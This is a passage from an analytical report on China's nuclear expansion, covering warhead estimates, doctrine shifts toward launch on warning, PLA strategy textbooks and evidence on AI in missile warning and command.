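Many of the new missiles can carry several warheads to help them get through missile defenses, as the 2013 edition called for. Tests have shown that the missiles can fly far enough, but not that they could get through an American defense. In September 2024 a DF-31B flew about 11,000 kilometers from Hainan island into the Pacific, the first such test since 1980. The Pentagon thinks the PLA was practicing a launch that it might use as a warning in a crisis. Decker Eveleth, an analyst whom Cheng cites, suggests that the PLA may have been simulating a launch on warning. In July 2026 China fired a missile from a submarine, which Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, counts as China's third Pacific test. The center says that China's motives for expanding its nuclear forces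 remain uncertain.

### The number of warheads

China had about 290 warheads in 2019. The *Nuclear Notebook*, a regular estimate by analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, put the total at roughly 500 in 2024. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) raised it to about 600, and the figure for 2026 is 620, the same as SIPRI's. Some of the year-to-year change may reflect new information available to analysts rather than new warheads.

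The 2013 edition correctly hinted that China's nuclear forces would grow. It called China's nuclear strength comparatively weak and advised building it up before negotiating (p. 178), but it gave no figure, and the advice did not suggest a doubling within seven years of 2019. The 2020 edition hinted at growth by omitting the University's earlier references to limits on China's nuclear forces, a change that Clay and Lee identified and Cheng cites. They published this finding in January 2022, after the silos had been discovered, so the deletion helped to explain the expansion but gave foreigners no advance warning of it.

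American intelligence forecasts were not much more accurate. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stockpile, then in the low 200s, to double in ten years, but it roughly tripled in four. The Pentagon still projects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that from 620 in 2026, China would have to add about 95 a year, which is close to the increase from 2024 to 2025 but nearly five times the latest increase. The Pentagon has also noted slower production in 2024. Its 2022 forecast of about 1,500 warheads by 2035 has not appeared in its reports since.

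China may be preparing to produce more material for nuclear weapons. In *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, Hui Zhang (2026) uses satellite images and Chinese sources to estimate that the country's capacity to enrich uranium will be about twice its 2020 level by the end of 2026. Zhang concludes that the expansion is probably for the weapons program as well as for nuclear power plants. Two new reactors could supply plutonium, and satellite images suggest that the first may already be operating.

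### Has the strategy changed?

In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argued that China was applying an old strategy to a new adversary. In Zhang's account, Chinese leaders have always sized their nuclear force against the country they considered the main threat. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped expanding its force and producing fissile material. Few of its missiles could reach the United States, which was almost an ally at the time.

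After 2011, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary. American missile defenses and weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles on the ground made the existing force too small to meet the old standard, a reliable ability to strike back. Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. If this is right, the 2013 edition could not have revealed the scale of the buildup, because China's leaders had not yet settled it. The 2020 edition could have drawn on that decision, but a book on open sale was an unlikely place to announce it.

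Gorgoń argues that the doctrine itself is changing, and considers the sensors and command system better evidence of this than the number of warheads. When China planned to respond only after a nuclear explosion, a few more minutes of warning made little difference. A country that builds satellites to gain those minutes probably plans to respond differently. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security likewise says that the ability to launch promptly would be a major departure from decades of Chinese policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) goes further and asks whether China still holds to its traditionally limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States.

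Zhang and Gorgoń partly describe different things. China can keep retaliation as the purpose of its nuclear weapons while changing when and how it would retaliate. Cheng's study supports this view. Cheng looked for five signs that China was abandoning no first use and found two, more warheads on missiles and higher alert, both of which a faster retaliatory force would also need. Cheng did not find the other three, which were exercises that include a Chinese first strike, official statements that omit the pledge, and growing calls to give it up. Cheng also thinks China probably does not seek parity with the United States.

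The Pentagon claims that China wants warheads of less than ten kilotons. Such weapons are harder to fit into a strategy of simple retaliation against cities, but the idea is not new. According to Zhang, the Chinese military proposed tactical nuclear weapons after the border clashes of 1969 to deter a Soviet invasion.

The weakness of Zhang's argument is that it can explain almost any amount of growth, because Beijing can always point to a new American weapon. The best test would be whether China stops expanding its arsenal once it can reliably retaliate, as it did in the 1980s. But outsiders do not know what its leaders would consider enough, especially since the United States announced a much larger missile defense, the Golden Dome, in January 2025. Chinese leaders may not know precisely either. Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening gaps in perception are shaping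 the nuclear relationship more than deliberate strategy. If so, searching the textbooks for a master plan is likely to make the buildup look more coherent than it was.

The military's book was a better guide to how China's forces would develop on launch on warning than a senior diplomat's statement. In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said that the practice violated no first use and urged all nuclear powers to abandon it. The Academy had taken the opposite view in 2013, and China's forces have since moved toward launch on warning.

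### AI in command

China is buying AI for its armed forces. Bresnick lists purchases for intelligence analysis and target recognition, and reports work on interpreting sensor data, combining data from different sources and protecting communications from jamming. These examples and the strike-planning system unveiled in 2026 show that the PLA wants AI to help commanders and has built at least one program to do so. Buying a program does not show that officers trust it or use it well, and none of these examples is specifically nuclear.

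*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) draws on interviews with foreign military personnel who had dealt with Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. It concludes that the PLA could have serious trouble with "dynamic targeting", meaning quickly finding and attacking targets it has not planned for. AI decision aids are supposed to help with this, so either they are not yet in wide use or they have not solved the problem. The study also lists falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among the effects of corruption, so a favorable Chinese account of an exercise with AI would need independent confirmation.

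The published AI research closest to nuclear command is on missile warning. Richter and Tom cite papers from 2017 and 2018 in which PLA-affiliated researchers used AI-assisted models to recognize ballistic missiles by combining data from several sensors. In a later study, researchers linked to the PLA's missile test complex at Korla tried to make detection faster and more automatic. The early papers predate the 2020 edition, whose section on early warning does not mention AI. They show that the PLA knew about the subject and that it was not too secret to publish, but not that a warning center used the models.

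Combining the data could weaken a safeguard. The United States requires two different kinds of sensor, normally a satellite and a radar, to confirm an attack before it retaliates. Suppose a Chinese satellite reports a launch but radar detects nothing. Under a two-sensor rule, the lack of radar confirmation would prevent retaliation. A program that combined the readings might instead give an 85 percent chance of attack, and an officer who saw only that number would not know that the sensors disagreed.

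Richter and Tom think China probably lacks such a two-sensor rule. Korda's reading of the Pentagon report is more reassuring, since radars that can corroborate a satellite alert would let China work much as the United States and Russia do. The disagreement is about procedure, which satellite images and missile tests do not show. Richter and Tom rely partly on the scarcity of Chinese proposals for political safeguards, but a government could have strict rules without publishing them. They acknowledge that a confident judgment is difficult.

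They also consider automated retaliation unlikely. In 2021 a writer in *PLA Daily* cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against it. But Richter and Tom report that a research director in the Rocket Force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. They do not specify the measures, so the report suggests that the force values speed but does not show that it has weakened launch controls.

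A sentence on p. 388 of the 2020 edition calls for the Rocket Force to use intelligent technology for "asymmetric counterweights". The Pentagon report interprets a related official term, "strategic counterbalance" (*zhanlüe zhiheng*), as including the buildup of nuclear forces to restrain the United States. This makes it more likely that the sentence covered nuclear missiles as well as conventional ones, but it does not assign AI a role in a decision to launch.

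A lack of evidence about AI in nuclear command means much less than a lack of evidence about silos would, because satellites can detect silo construction but not the installation of software. The case against automatic launch therefore depends on the leadership's insistence on central control, its distrust of its own officers, and Xi's statement in Lima. None of these suggests that the PLA has kept AI out of sorting warning data, so the public record leaves open the possibility that it uses AI for that task.

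### How far ahead the books were

For requests that outsiders can check, the interval between the text and the first public sign of a result varied widely:

| Request | Text | Public sign | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 2013 edition | Radars from 2009; at least one satellite by 2019 | Partly under way already |
| Missiles with several warheads | 2013 edition | DF-5B in 2015, DF-41 in 2020 | 2 to 7 years |
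| More intercontinental missiles | 2013 edition | New silo fields from 2020 | About 7 years |
| High alert | University's 2015 textbook | About 24 warheads on missiles in 2024 | About 9 years, for part of the force |
| Launch on warning | Permitted in the 2013 edition | Pentagon reports implementation in 2023 | 10 years, and perhaps not complete |
| New missile submarines | 2013 edition | Next class expected in the late 2020s or early 2030s | More than 13 years |
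| Intelligent technology for the Rocket Force | 2020 edition | No confirmed use in nuclear command | Unknown |

The dates are when public signs appeared, so the real intervals may have been shorter. The table also leaves out requests too vague to test. Still, it suggests that the strategy books are a fairly good guide to what the PLA wants but a poor guide to how much of it China will build or when. The submarines show that a request in an authoritative book can remain unfulfilled for more than a decade, even when the leadership is spending heavily on nuclear weapons.

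Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb AI much more slowly than it advances, because they have to change their training, doctrine and routines. Although AI could be fielded faster than a submarine because software doesn't have to be built in a shipyard, the Rocket Force could easily still be working on a 2020 request in 2026. Outsiders might also learn of the result years late, if at all.
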